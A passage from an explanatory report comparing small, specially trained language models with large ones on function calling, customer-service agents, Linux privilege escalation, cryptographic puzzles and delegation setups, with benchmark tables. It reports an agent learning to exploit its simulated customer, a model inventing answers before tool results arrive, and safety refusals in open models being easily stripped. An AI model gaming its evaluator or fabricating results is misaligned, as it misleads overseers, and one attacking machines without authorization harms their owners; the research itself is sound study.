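| 8 | GPT-4o (May 2024), prompted | not public | 83.1% |
| 14 | xLAM-7b-r | 7B | 80.3% |
| 15 | Nemotron-340b, prompted | 340B | 80.2% |
| 17 | xLAM-7b-fc-r | 7B | 80.2% |
| 19 | GPT-4o (May 2024), function-calling mode | not public | 79.6% |

The 7B specialists matched a general model almost 50 times their size. They scored higher than GPT-4o when it used its built-in function-calling mode, but lower than GPT-4o when the functions were described in an ordinary prompt.

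The overall score also doesn't show large weaknesses on particular kinds of request. On requests that needed several calls at once, xLAM-7b-r scored 63% and the prompted GPT-4o scored 92%. In one mode, Mistral Large ranked 18th overall even though it correctly declined only 0.3% of the requests that no function could answer.

Some of the specialists' advantage came from having trained on a particular prompt format. On ToolQuery, a separate set of 60 information tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 63% to 37% when it had to use the xLAM developers' own format. The largest xLAM model, which had trained on that format, rose from 68% to 73%.

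ToolACE, another family from 2024, relied even more on generated data. *HyFunc* (2026) describes its pipeline, in which several agents act out dialogues and two layers of checks filter the results. The paper also describes Hammer, a family of small models whose developers masked functions in the training data to reduce overfitting. Overfitting was a reasonable worry, and later retests on altered tasks check for it directly.

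### Turning the check into a reward

Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of check as a reward. The strictest version gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. A graded version gives separate credit for a valid format, the right function name and each correct input. If the model calls convert_currency with the right amount but swaps the two currencies, only one of the three inputs is correct. The exact-match reward is then 0, while a graded reward that weights format, name and inputs equally is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.78.

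Partial credit helps early in training, when every attempt in a group might otherwise score 0. But it also scores a useless call almost as high as a correct one. In a payment system, a call that is correct except for the recipient is worse than no call.

*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of reward. Its models, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, choose from 1,419 functions, too many to describe in one prompt. The model first splits the user's request into steps. A search program then finds up to 15 candidate functions for each step, and the model picks one.

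The reward for picking is exact match. The reward for planning depends on how well the search works with the steps the model wrote. It combines

precision = matched steps / all steps

recall = (1/N) × Σ 1/rank

where N is the number of functions the request needs, and the sum runs over the needed functions that the search found, each with its rank in the results. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two.

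Suppose a user wants a flight and a hotel, and the model writes three steps. The search ranks the right flight function first for one step and the right hotel function second for another, and the third step matches nothing. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.71. Dropping the third step would raise the reward to 0.86.

### Choosing better than a 402-billion-parameter teacher

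Zhou and colleagues first trained three Qwen3 models to imitate examples from Llama-4-Maverick, a general model with 402 billion parameters, and then trained them by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on 2,124 new requests from ToolBench, a public collection of functions and requests. A model succeeds only if it picks exactly the functions the request needs.

| Model | Complete and correct selections |
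|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, best of four methods | 30.6% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, same method as the small models | 10.1% |

Even the smallest model beat its teacher by 7 points, far more than the sampling error of about 1 point. Most of the improvement came from imitation, which brought the 8B model to 36.2% before reinforcement learning added 5.3 points.

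The comparison somewhat favors the small models, though. ToolBench's original answers included functions that the requests didn't need, so Zhou and colleagues used Maverick to help filter the answers for both training and testing. The small models saw thousands of these filtered answers and could learn which functions count as necessary in this dataset, while Maverick had only a few examples in its prompt. The trained models also worked on other collections of functions without retraining, which partly answers this objection, although Moore (2026) notes in *Small AI Models Can Outperform Much Larger Models* that performance varied.

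Moore also points out that the study tested only which functions the models chose and never ran them. The best model still made an error on more than half of the requests. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a 4B model trained to search for functions and choose among them selected only 27% of the functions it needed in one test scenario. Other training methods made its final choices worse than the base model's because they shifted its effort towards searching.

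### Conversations with customers

τ²-Bench tests longer work. The agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the company's written policy and leave its database in the correct final state. The benchmark has about 300 tasks, and each typically takes 5 to 20 rounds of conversation.

In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models at Alibaba for this kind of work. They began with simple sequences, such as finding a flight, booking it and confirming it. After each round of training, a larger model added branches, such as a sold-out flight, and turned each branch into a new task. Some simulated customers also try to mislead the agent. In one task, a basketball coach nominates a player for an award and says the school has confirmed the player's eligibility. The records show the player's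 grades are too low, so the agent must refuse the nomination but still make a permitted change to the player's profile.

The reward was the share of a task's sub-goals that the agent completed, as judged by the general model Qwen3-235B. After three rounds, AgenticQwen-8B averaged 47.4 across the three τ²-Bench domains and four groups of BFCL conversations, compared with 23.8 for its base model and 52.0 for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B had also written the new tasks and played the customers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that further rounds would bring diminishing returns as the small model approaches Qwen3-235B's performance.

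In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) from Baidu and Tsinghua University replaced the judging model with an exact check. They built over 2,000 simulated businesses whose databases enforce the rules. For example, if a flight over $1,000 needs a manager's approval, the database can reject a ticket issued without it. Many tasks start right next to a limit, so one careless action breaks a rule.

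The exact check also allows a reward for partial progress:

P = 1 − D(current, target) / D(start, target)

where D counts the records by which two versions of the database differ. Suppose the target contains four records that the starting database lacks. Adding one of them correctly raises P from 0 to 0.25, and the reward for that call is 0.25. A call that breaks a rule earns a penalty.

Plain GRPO encourages everything in a successful attempt, including the mistakes. Zeng and colleagues use these rewards to discourage those mistakes by subtracting the penalty for a harmful call from that call's advantage. The penalty can be too small to make the advantage negative. When two of eight attempts succeed, a call that undoes a quarter of the progress in a successful attempt has its advantage reduced from +1.73 to +1.48, so the call is still encouraged. The 8B model still learned faster with the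 correction, but the 32B model gained less from it.

| Model | Simulated customer | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the base model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.8% |
| LOGIGEN-8B, imitation only | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.1% |
| LOGIGEN-8B, with reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, the base model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.7% |
| LOGIGEN-32B, imitation only | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.5% |
| LOGIGEN-32B, with reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.5% |
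| DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 85.4% |

The 32B model matches its teacher, which is about 20 times its size and was tested with the same simulated customer. The match with GPT-5 is less certain because GPT-5 was tested with a different simulated customer. The strongest models in the comparison, all from 2025 or January 2026, scored 85% to 88%.

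Reinforcement learning hardly improved on imitation here, but it needed much less data from the teacher. The versions trained by imitation alone learned from 20,000 recordings, while those that also used reinforcement learning started from about 3,000 and gained another 17 to 18 points by learning from their own attempts.

Zeng and colleagues also found that an agent can learn to exploit its simulated customer. When they trained an agent with a very predictable version of DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its training rewards rose quickly. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on the shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. An agent trained with a more varied customer did not show this decline. The main LOGIGEN models were trained with the varied customer, but they were tested with the same DeepSeek model, so they may do somewhat worse with real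 people.

### Where the small models' advantage ends

Function calling suits small models for several reasons. A call is short, which leaves little room for error. The model chooses from a list of functions, and their descriptions contain most of what it needs to know to choose. Developers can check a call exactly and with almost no compute, so they can filter large amounts of generated data or run many training attempts. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a model nearly five times larger scored only 4 points higher, which suggests that size matters little for this kind of problem.

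*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) gives an idea of when it starts to matter. Each of its conversations contains four tasks.

| Model | One tool | Several tools | Needs clarification | First task | Fourth task | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE2-8B | 62.1% | 37.9% | 34.0% | 72.3% | 39.8% | 7.4% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 62.1% | 29.3% | 24.2% | 52.7% | 34.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 33.6% | 39.8% | 73.1% | 40.2% | 9.0% |
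| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 62.1% | 39.1% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 71.1% | 44.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6% | 40.2% | 52.3% | 78.1% | 50.4% | 14.5% |

The two specialists do at least as well as the best large models on tasks that need one tool, but they fall behind Claude and Gemini on tasks that require several tools or asking the user a question. Their training data may partly explain this. Zeng and colleagues argue that developers often start from a successful series of calls and invent a request to fit it, so the data rarely includes failed actions or users who change their requests.

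No model does well over a whole conversation. ToolACE2-8B's success rates on the four tasks are 72%, 59%, 47% and 40%. If failures were independent, it would complete 8.0% of conversations, close to the actual 7.4%. A model that usually succeeds at each task will still fail most long conversations. GPT-5 does no better than the specialists, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

Small models also have trouble with long conversations. AgenticQwen-8B trails Qwen3-235B by 13.5 points on BFCL's long-context conversations, but by only 3 points on average across the other six groups of tasks. Lyu and colleagues attribute similar shortfalls in web search to their small models' 40,000-token limit. That limit can't fully explain the gap on long conversations, because their 30-billion-parameter model has the same limit and scores 55.5% on them, slightly above Qwen3-235B.

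Reliability is also a problem for anyone deploying such an agent. The LOGIGEN-32B model trained by imitation solves 81.6% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but only 56.1% of them four times out of four. A business that handles the same kind of refund every day needs the second figure to be high.

A small model may not need narrow training to call tools well. In the four-task conversations, the general Qwen3-8B with reasoning does about as well as ToolACE2-8B. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained for coding, office work and tool use together beats Qwen3.5-9B on a range of agent benchmarks.

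## A security task: gaining administrator rights on a test machine

Privilege escalation is a more hazardous skill than those in the earlier cases. An intruder often starts with an ordinary user's account, which gives access to little beyond that user's own files. Privilege escalation means using that account to gain control of the administrator account, called root on Linux, which can read, change or delete anything on the machine. Organizations also hire penetration testers to attack their systems in this way and report the weaknesses.

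The task suits reinforcement learning because it is easy to check whether the agent controls the administrator account. Normann and colleagues at TU Wien used the task to train PrivEsc-LLM 4B, a specialist model built on Qwen3-4B. Their study is the clearest test so far of whether narrow training can give a small model a hazardous skill.

The test machines come from an earlier project at the same university. For *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) built 12 Linux machines, each secure except for one deliberate weakness in its configuration. They took the kinds of weakness from online training courses, and two professional testers judged the selection typical of practice competitions. A tester with seven years' experience, who had about five minutes per machine, gained administrator rights on nine of the 12, although one success relied on something learned from an earlier machine.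 One conventional automated tool succeeded on two machines, and another succeeded on one. GPT-4-Turbo, without hints or other help, succeeded on a third of the machines.

### Practice machines with one class left out

Normann and colleagues wrote ten programs, called generators, that can each produce any number of practice machines. Machines from the same generator share one class of weakness but differ in their details. A generator could have accidentally recreated a test machine, and the agent could then have passed the test from memory, so they removed the test machines' specific names and values from the generators or checked that they were absent.

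The researchers also left one class of weakness out of the training. Ten of the 12 test scenarios belong to classes the agent practised, and one to the withheld class. The remaining scenario had no close counterpart in training, but the untrained model could already solve it. They didn't use the test machines to choose between versions of the model. Because those machines are public, Qwen's original training data could still have included them. That would have helped the untrained model too, so it is unlikely to explain the gain from the specialized training.

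In the first stage, the model imitated recordings of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open model, attacking practice machines. The researchers compared several kinds of recording, using 2,000 of each and testing the results in 500 runs on new practice machines. The student succeeded in 73.2% of runs when the teacher had to find the weakness itself, but in 65.2% when the teacher knew the solution in advance, even though the researchers had removed the solution from what the student saw. A teacher that already knows the solution needs to explore less and recover from fewer wrong turns, so its recordings contain few examples of either. Removing the teacher's written reasoning from the more successful kind of recording lowered the student's score from 73.2% to 56.4%, which fits what Shen and colleagues found in software repair.

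The second stage was reinforcement learning using a close variant of GRPO, with eight attempts per machine and at most 20 rounds per attempt. A round is one reply from the model, which can contain several commands. The main reward depended on whether the software verified that the agent had administrator rights. A fast success earned up to 0.1 extra, and an attempt with an invalid command lost 0.05, so every success still earned more than every failure.

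The researchers also tried a bonus for succeeding in fewer rounds, but it taught the agent to often try familiar attacks in the first round, before seeing any evidence that they would work. After 1,000 training steps, the two versions with this bonus succeeded in 75% and 79% of runs on new practice machines, compared with 83% and 87% for otherwise identical versions without it. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, but the combined difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

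All four versions also got worse on new machines late in training while still doing well on the training machines. The researchers avoided much of this overfitting by using the model from step 300.

### Scores within 20 rounds

In the main test, each model attempted each of the 12 scenarios ten times, for a total of 120 runs.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
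| Qwen3-4B, after SFT | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B, after SFT and RL | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | $0.012 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.5% | $0.0285 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

Imitation added 38 points and reinforcement learning another 14. Size alone helped much less within the same model family. The best result for Qwen3-14B was 51.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter version did worse than the newer 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers started from.

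With a limit of five rounds, the specialist beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%. The specialist had trained under a 20-round limit with a small reward for speed, while Claude's instructions contained no explicit request to be efficient. The result shows that the specialist had learned where to look first, but not that it would still win if Claude were told that speed mattered.

At 20 rounds, the test is too easy to show how much further ahead a stronger model might be. Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model from April 2026, solved every run, and the teacher, an inexpensive general model, failed only once.

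The choice of recordings affected scores far more than reward design did. Scores ranged from 51% to 73% depending on the recordings, while the four reward designs peaked between 87% and 90% on new practice machines, a range that chance could easily produce. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that reward design is the main source of gains from this kind of reinforcement learning, but the specialist's paper was revised in November 2026, and the revised results don't support that. The survey gives the specialist's score as 95.8%, a figure from before the revision.

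Better software can also help a small model without any training. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, tested two general models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the same 12 machines. Each solved only one machine at first. Their typical mistakes were trying commands at random, repeating them and ignoring useful output.

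The researchers then gave the models reference material and a checklist, and had them analyze each result before acting. With these additions and a one-line hint about where to look, each model solved eight machines, as many as GPT-4o did with hints alone. Without the hints, the additions helped the small models only a little. Probst and colleagues conclude that these models have more trouble finding a weakness than using it.

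That 67% is a much weaker result than the specialist's 93.3%, both because of the hints and because Probst and colleagues counted a machine as solved if any of three runs succeeded. A model with a 31% chance of succeeding in each run on every machine would be expected to score about 67% on that measure.

### All eight failures in one class

The specialist succeeded in 112 of 120 runs (93.3%). According to the scenario-by-scenario results of Normann and colleagues, it succeeded in only two of the ten runs of the scenario from the withheld class, but in all 110 runs of the other scenarios.

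| Model | The other 11 scenarios, 110 runs | Withheld class, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, after SFT | 95 | 0 |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B | 110 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 110 | 10 |

The specialist therefore had a perfect record on the classes it had practised and succeeded only 20% of the time on the one it had not. The headline score depends on how the test mixes the two. If w is the share of runs from unpractised classes, and the agent does equally badly on all of them, its expected score is

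S = (1 − w) × 100% + w × 20%

Here w = 1/12, so S is 93.3%. If half the scenarios had come from unpractised classes, S would be 60%. The 20% is uncertain, since ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 51%, and a single scenario may not be typical of unpractised classes.

Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google about eight times the specialist's size, showed the opposite pattern. Without special training, it solved the withheld scenario all ten times but failed in about a fifth of the other runs. It had broader knowledge than the specialist but was less reliable on the tasks the specialist had practised.

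In every failed run, the specialist identified the weakness and usually got part of the way, but then repeated actions that were not working. Allowing it 60 rounds raised its successes only from two to three. Normann and colleagues suggest that the base model knew too little about the technology involved, and that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens behavior a model already has.

The failure suggests that skill at nine or ten kinds of attack did not give the agent a general ability to attack machines. As with the single-repository experts in software repair, the developers have to know in advance what to train for. A 4-billion-parameter model may still be able to learn this class of attack, since the agent never practised it and the same base model became perfect on ten other scenarios after practice.

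The perfect record was also partly luck. When the researchers repeated the test with the same instructions, the specialist failed 24 of 240 new runs, a success rate of 90.0%. If the repeat divided its runs equally among the scenarios, as the first test did, only 20 were in the withheld class, so at least four failures occurred in the other 11 scenarios. The success rate on those 11 could still be as high as 98%.

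In the repeat, the researchers also tested two other versions of the instructions. The untrained model's score fell from 42.1% to 21.7% when they cut its instructions to the bare task, while the specialist scored between 88% and 92% with all three versions. Training had evidently taught the specialist much of what the longer instructions told it to do.

### What a success costs

The cost per success is the average cost of a run, including failed runs, divided by the success rate. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.7 costs about 83 times as much as the specialist. The specialist's figure assumes a $1,999 consumer graphics card in use half the time for three years, and it includes the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer.

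The two training stages took about 13 hours on four H100 processors, which would cost $121 to rent. The saving per success compared with Claude is about 17.4 cents, so the training pays for itself after

$121.08 / ($0.1759 − $0.0021) ≈ 700 successes

The specialist looks especially economical when compared with Claude. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about half a cent per success, only 2.2 times as much as the specialist, and is more reliable. The break-even point against DeepSeek is about 47,000 successes by the same calculation. The $121 also leaves out the cost of collecting the teacher's recordings, trying other designs and testing the results, so it is closer to the cost of repeating a known method than of developing one.

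For a legitimate user, the stronger reason to choose the specialist is that it can run on a consumer graphics card. PrivEsc-LLM 4B needs 8 gigabytes for its parameters and fits on the 32-gigabyte card used in the study, while DeepSeek V4 Flash needs about 160 gigabytes.

### What the test leaves out

The agent starts with a working account on the target machine. Probst and colleagues used the same starting point and explicitly excluded gaining that first access, stealing credentials, attacking over a network and moving between machines. A real intrusion usually needs at least some of these.

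No administrator is there to notice the agent's commands or close its account, so acting conspicuously has no consequences for the agent. Every machine also has a weakness. Normann and colleagues point out that their test therefore can't show whether the agent would recognize a secure machine and stop, or report a weakness that isn't there.

The scenarios are also textbook ones. Happe and colleagues included only configuration mistakes, not flaws in particular software versions. They argue that such exercises are not toy problems, citing interviews in which professional testers said they spend most of their time on known weaknesses and insecure settings. That is a fair defense of the skill's practical value, but a real machine has thousands of settings, and any weakness in it may belong to a class that nobody chose for training.

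The study therefore shows reliable performance on one step of an attack under favorable conditions. It is a much narrower test than the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, discussed later.

### Reinforcement learning on cryptographic puzzles

Normann and colleagues believe they were the first to apply reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to an interactive security task. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács did something similar earlier in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025). They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to solve puzzles in which text is hidden behind weak encryption. The model could write and run short programs up to four times per puzzle. It is debatable whether this counts as an interactive security task, since the model doesn't attack a machine.

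The untrained model often wrote a suitable program and then made up an answer without waiting for the result. The researchers gave small rewards for valid tool calls and working code, and a larger one for the right answer. They also penalized the model for answering too soon. They trained one version with hints, one without, and one with hints only in the first half of training.

| Training | New puzzles of the same kinds | 120 outside puzzles | 135 multiple-choice questions |
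|---|---|---|---|
| With hints | 90% | 18% (+11 points) | 4% (no change) |
| Without hints | 88% | 8% (+1) | 3% (−1) |
| Hints at first, then none | 90% | 18% (+11) | 19% (+15) |

Each score is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight tries. The study's results tables list the untrained model's score on new puzzles of the same kinds as 10%, but its introduction lists it as 35%, so the size of the gain is unclear. The trained models were unreliable. They solved only 14% to 24% of the new puzzles in at least five of the eight tries, whereas PrivEsc-LLM 4B solved 11 scenarios in all ten tries.

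The outside puzzles come from picoCTF, an online competition for school students. The 11-point gain is probably real, and the low scores understate it, because 95 of the 120 puzzles came with files the agent couldn't handle efficiently. The version trained without hints did almost as well as the others on new puzzles of the kinds it had trained on but barely improved on the outside ones, so testing only on familiar kinds would not have revealed the difference.

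The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence of transfer. The questions had four to eight options. If each had one correct answer, eight random guesses would include it on about two thirds of the questions, even if every question had eight options. A model that scores 19% therefore does much worse than guessing. The 15-point gain may mean that the model got better at giving answers in a usable form, not that it learned more cryptography.

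Other small security agents have learned only by imitation. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues built 658 practice challenges covering several areas of security. Two larger models solved 274 of them, and Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on recordings of 486 successful attempts. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.9% of the tasks across three benchmarks, with one attempt at each. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as comparable to DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger general model. The score is far below PrivEsc-LLM 4B's, but the tasks are much more varied, and the agent could not practise each kind in advance.

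Zhuo and colleagues also found that giving the teachers published solutions as hints was crucial. This is compatible with the finding that uninformed teachers are better, because the hints helped weak teachers solve more challenges and so produced more recordings, while Normann and colleagues compared equal numbers of recordings from a teacher that rarely needed help.

### The argument for a local security agent

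The researchers built a small attacker to keep clients' data confidential. A penetration test produces a record of a client's weaknesses, often along with passwords and customer data, and a tester who uses a cloud model has to send all of this to another company. Running a model on the tester's own computer avoids this. It also lets other researchers repeat the results without depending on a closed model that may change.

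Cisco makes the same argument for a purely defensive tool. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) used imitation and then reinforcement learning to train models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters to find which files in a codebase contain a given type of weakness. The largest model approaches GPT-5.5's performance on a 500-task benchmark. It costs less than $0.002 per task, and a company can run it without sending its source code anywhere. Its score is still low, at 0.223, where 1 would mean naming every vulnerable file and no others.

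Normann and colleagues acknowledge that their model could help attackers. They trained it only on weaknesses that were already public, kept all experiments in isolated containers and introduced no new attack methods. They released the model and its recordings so that others can check the results and study defenses. These precautions mean that the model adds little to what attackers could already read about, but they do less to address the risk from its reliability, which the training improved and attackers would also want.

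The low price probably matters less for misuse than the lack of outside controls on a model that runs on the user's own computer. Claude Opus 4.7 costs about 18 cents per success, which would deter hardly anyone, but a company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Refusals built into an open model are also easy to get around. Of the models Probst and colleagues tested, only Llama 3.1 8B refused to attack the test machines, and they replaced it with a public version from which someone had already removed the safety training.

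## Teams of small models in place of one general agent

PrivEsc-LLM 4B can do one step of an attack, and most of the other specialists are about as narrow. For longer or more varied jobs, a developer can combine small models with each other or with a large one, and someone intent on misuse could do the same. A large model can run the job and delegate routine parts to small models, or a small model can coordinate and call larger models for the hard parts. Developers can also split the job in advance into a fixed pipeline of narrow steps, so no model has to decide what to do next.

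All of these systems still need general ability, which can come from the model in charge, the models it calls, or the people who designed the pipeline and check its output.

### A small helper for a large coding agent

A coding agent has to build software and run its tests repeatedly, and one test run can print tens of thousands of tokens. That output stays in the agent's context, so the model processes it again at every later step. In *Terminus-4B*, Garg, Nitin and Huang (2026) at Microsoft trained Qwen3-4B to run builds and tests for a frontier model.

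The main agent sends the helper a request in plain language, such as "run the tests and report which ones fail." The helper runs the commands, with a default limit of ten turns, and returns a short summary. On one hand-picked task, the main agent used 2.46 million tokens when it ran the commands itself and 740,000 when it delegated them. The average reduction was much smaller.

The helper first imitated recordings of frontier models doing the same job, then practised on about 2,700 tasks with GRPO. No unit test can grade a summary, so a frontier model compared each attempt with a reference attempt and scored it. The reward was

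r = ½ (quality − faults) + ½ summary

where "quality" is the average score for how well the helper ran the commands, "faults" the average for mistakes such as invented results, and "summary" the average for the final report. The report counts for half because the main agent sees nothing else. A helper that runs all the right commands and then writes only that the build failed has done little good.

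Without the imitation stage, the reward stalled at about 20, whereas with imitation first it started at about 37 and rose above 50. The base model apparently had too little knowledge of the job to produce good attempts by chance, the same problem that Yang and colleagues had with hard web tasks.

On SWE-bench Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main agent, *Terminus-4B* reports these results.

| Helper | Change in frontier-model tokens | Main agent's own terminal commands, per task | Helper reports after which the main agent ran its own command |
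|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.8 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | +0.5% | 1.9 | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, after SFT | −13% | 1.1 | – |
| Terminus-4B | −13% | 1.0 | 14% |

The typical saving on this benchmark was therefore 13%. The roughly 30% figure in the paper's summary is the largest saving across all the tests. Imitation alone produced the full 13%, and reinforcement learning mainly made the reports more trustworthy. The main agent still relied on them less than on reports from a frontier model, after which it ran its own command only 4% to 6% of the time.

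The share of tasks solved stayed close to 30% with every helper. With about 731 tasks, the sampling error is a little under 2 points, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

In a stricter test, the main agent had no terminal and had to send every command through the helper. On 150 tasks from C# projects, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 44% to 48% regardless of which model was the helper. With the untrained helper, Opus had to make another call immediately after receiving a report, about 1.5 times per task. With Terminus-4B, that fell to 0.89 times per task, the same as with a second copy of Opus as the helper, and the work used about 20% fewer frontier-model tokens.

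The helper matches a frontier model, but its job is very small. Claude still reads the bug report, works out what is wrong, writes the fix and decides what to ask the helper.

### Which steps a small model can take over

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, studied how much of an agent's work is simple enough to delegate. They wrote 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty, all using the same eight simple tools and a made-up database. They tested 16 open general models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-5 in 16,542 total runs. The best open model overall was Google's Gemma 4 26B.

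| Level | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 100% | 80.0% |
| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Choosing a path based on a result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining sources that conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Long planning under fixed constraints | 0% | 10.2% |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The overall tie is statistically solid, because Karmakar and Chatterjee chose a 10-point margin in advance and the difference falls well inside it. But the tie is partly due to one odd summary task, which accounts for all nine of GPT-5's failures on the easiest level. GPT-5 used technical terms that the checker did not recognize. Karmakar and Chatterjee count these as real failures because smaller models passed the same check. If the nine failures counted as passes, GPT-5 would score 63%.

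The results for long planning are also less clear than they look in the table. GPT-5 beat Gemma, but there were only five tasks, and neither model was reliable on them. GPT-5 passed five of its 49 runs (10%), while Ministral 3 8B, another open model, passed 16%. GPT-5 was also about nine months old when the study appeared, so the gap to the frontier was probably wider than these results show.

The firmest result is that reliability falls quickly as tasks become more complex. A 3-billion-parameter model passed 88% of runs on single tool calls, but no open model reliably passed even 60% once a task required it to choose a path, combine sources or plan. Within this range, size was a poor guide to performance. A 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored highest of the open models at combining sources, and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one on nearly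 every level.

Small models are much cheaper for the steps they can do. Gemma cost about 0.2 cents per completed task on a Mac, 15 times less than GPT-5, but it was only three times cheaper on a rented server processor. None of the models had special training for these tasks, so a model trained for them might complete more of the levels.

### A small coordinator with larger models to call

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer hard questions by coordinating a search engine, a program for running code and several other models, including GPT-5. At each turn, the small model reasons about what it needs, picks a tool or a model and writes the request.

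The researchers trained the coordinator with GRPO. Only right answers earned a reward, which was larger if the coordinator worked cheaply and quickly and followed the user's stated preferences about tools. The researchers changed the available tools and their prices between training tasks so the coordinator could not memorize which model to call.

They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), FRAMES (factual questions that need several searches) and τ²-Bench, the customer-service test. The cost is an average over the first two.

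| Model in charge | What it can call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Tools and models, including GPT-5 | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B, trained | Tools and models, including GPT-5 | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B, trained | Tools and a new set of models | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8¢ |
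| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 | Tools and models, including GPT-5 | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ |

An 8-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5 on all three tests at under a third of the cost, but GPT-5 is one of the models it calls. On Humanity's Last Exam, access to the larger models raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points, and training added 6.5 more. Training's biggest effect was to cut the cost by two thirds, because the untrained model called GPT-5 far more often than necessary.

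The coordinator's score drops when the larger models change. With a new set that included Claude Opus 4.1 but did not list GPT-5, the coordinator scored 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, only slightly more than the 19.8 Claude Opus 4.1 scores by itself with basic tools. Its score on τ²-Bench fell by more than 31 points. Its score on FRAMES hardly changed, probably because those questions depend more on search.

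The coordinator had still learned something general about delegating. With the unfamiliar set, it scored higher than all six other models that Su and colleagues tested in the same role, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. So a small model can learn to assign work, but the system needs a strong general model available to do it.

### When delegation makes things worse

In the table above, GPT-5 lost 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam when it could call other models as well as basic tools. It sent most of its requests to GPT-5 mini, a weaker model. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 15 points with access to the same models, and it mostly called GPT-5. The effect depended on whether the model delegated to one stronger or weaker than itself.

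Adding a cheap helper can also raise the total cost. In the Microsoft tests, the cost rose slightly because the main agent repeated a lot of the work that the untrained 4B helper had already done.

Dividing a job into stages can lower performance even when a single model does all of them. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested a prompt that told the model to plan, then act, then submit. They expected it to stop models from giving up early, but it lowered the scores of all four models they tried, by 5 to 33 points. Ministral 3 8B, which lost the most, obeyed the instruction not to use tools while planning and then wrote out an answer without ever using them.

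GitHub describes similar trouble in a product in *How we made GitHub Copilot CLI more selective about delegation*. Helpers repeated searches the main agent had already done, or failed because they had out-of-date file paths, while the main agent waited. GitHub changed the agent to delegate less readily. This is an engineering account rather than a controlled study, and the experiments above each cover only a few models. Together they suggest that delegation helps when the request is easy to state and the main agent can use the answer without checking it.

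### Isolated code and the Claude Mythos dispute

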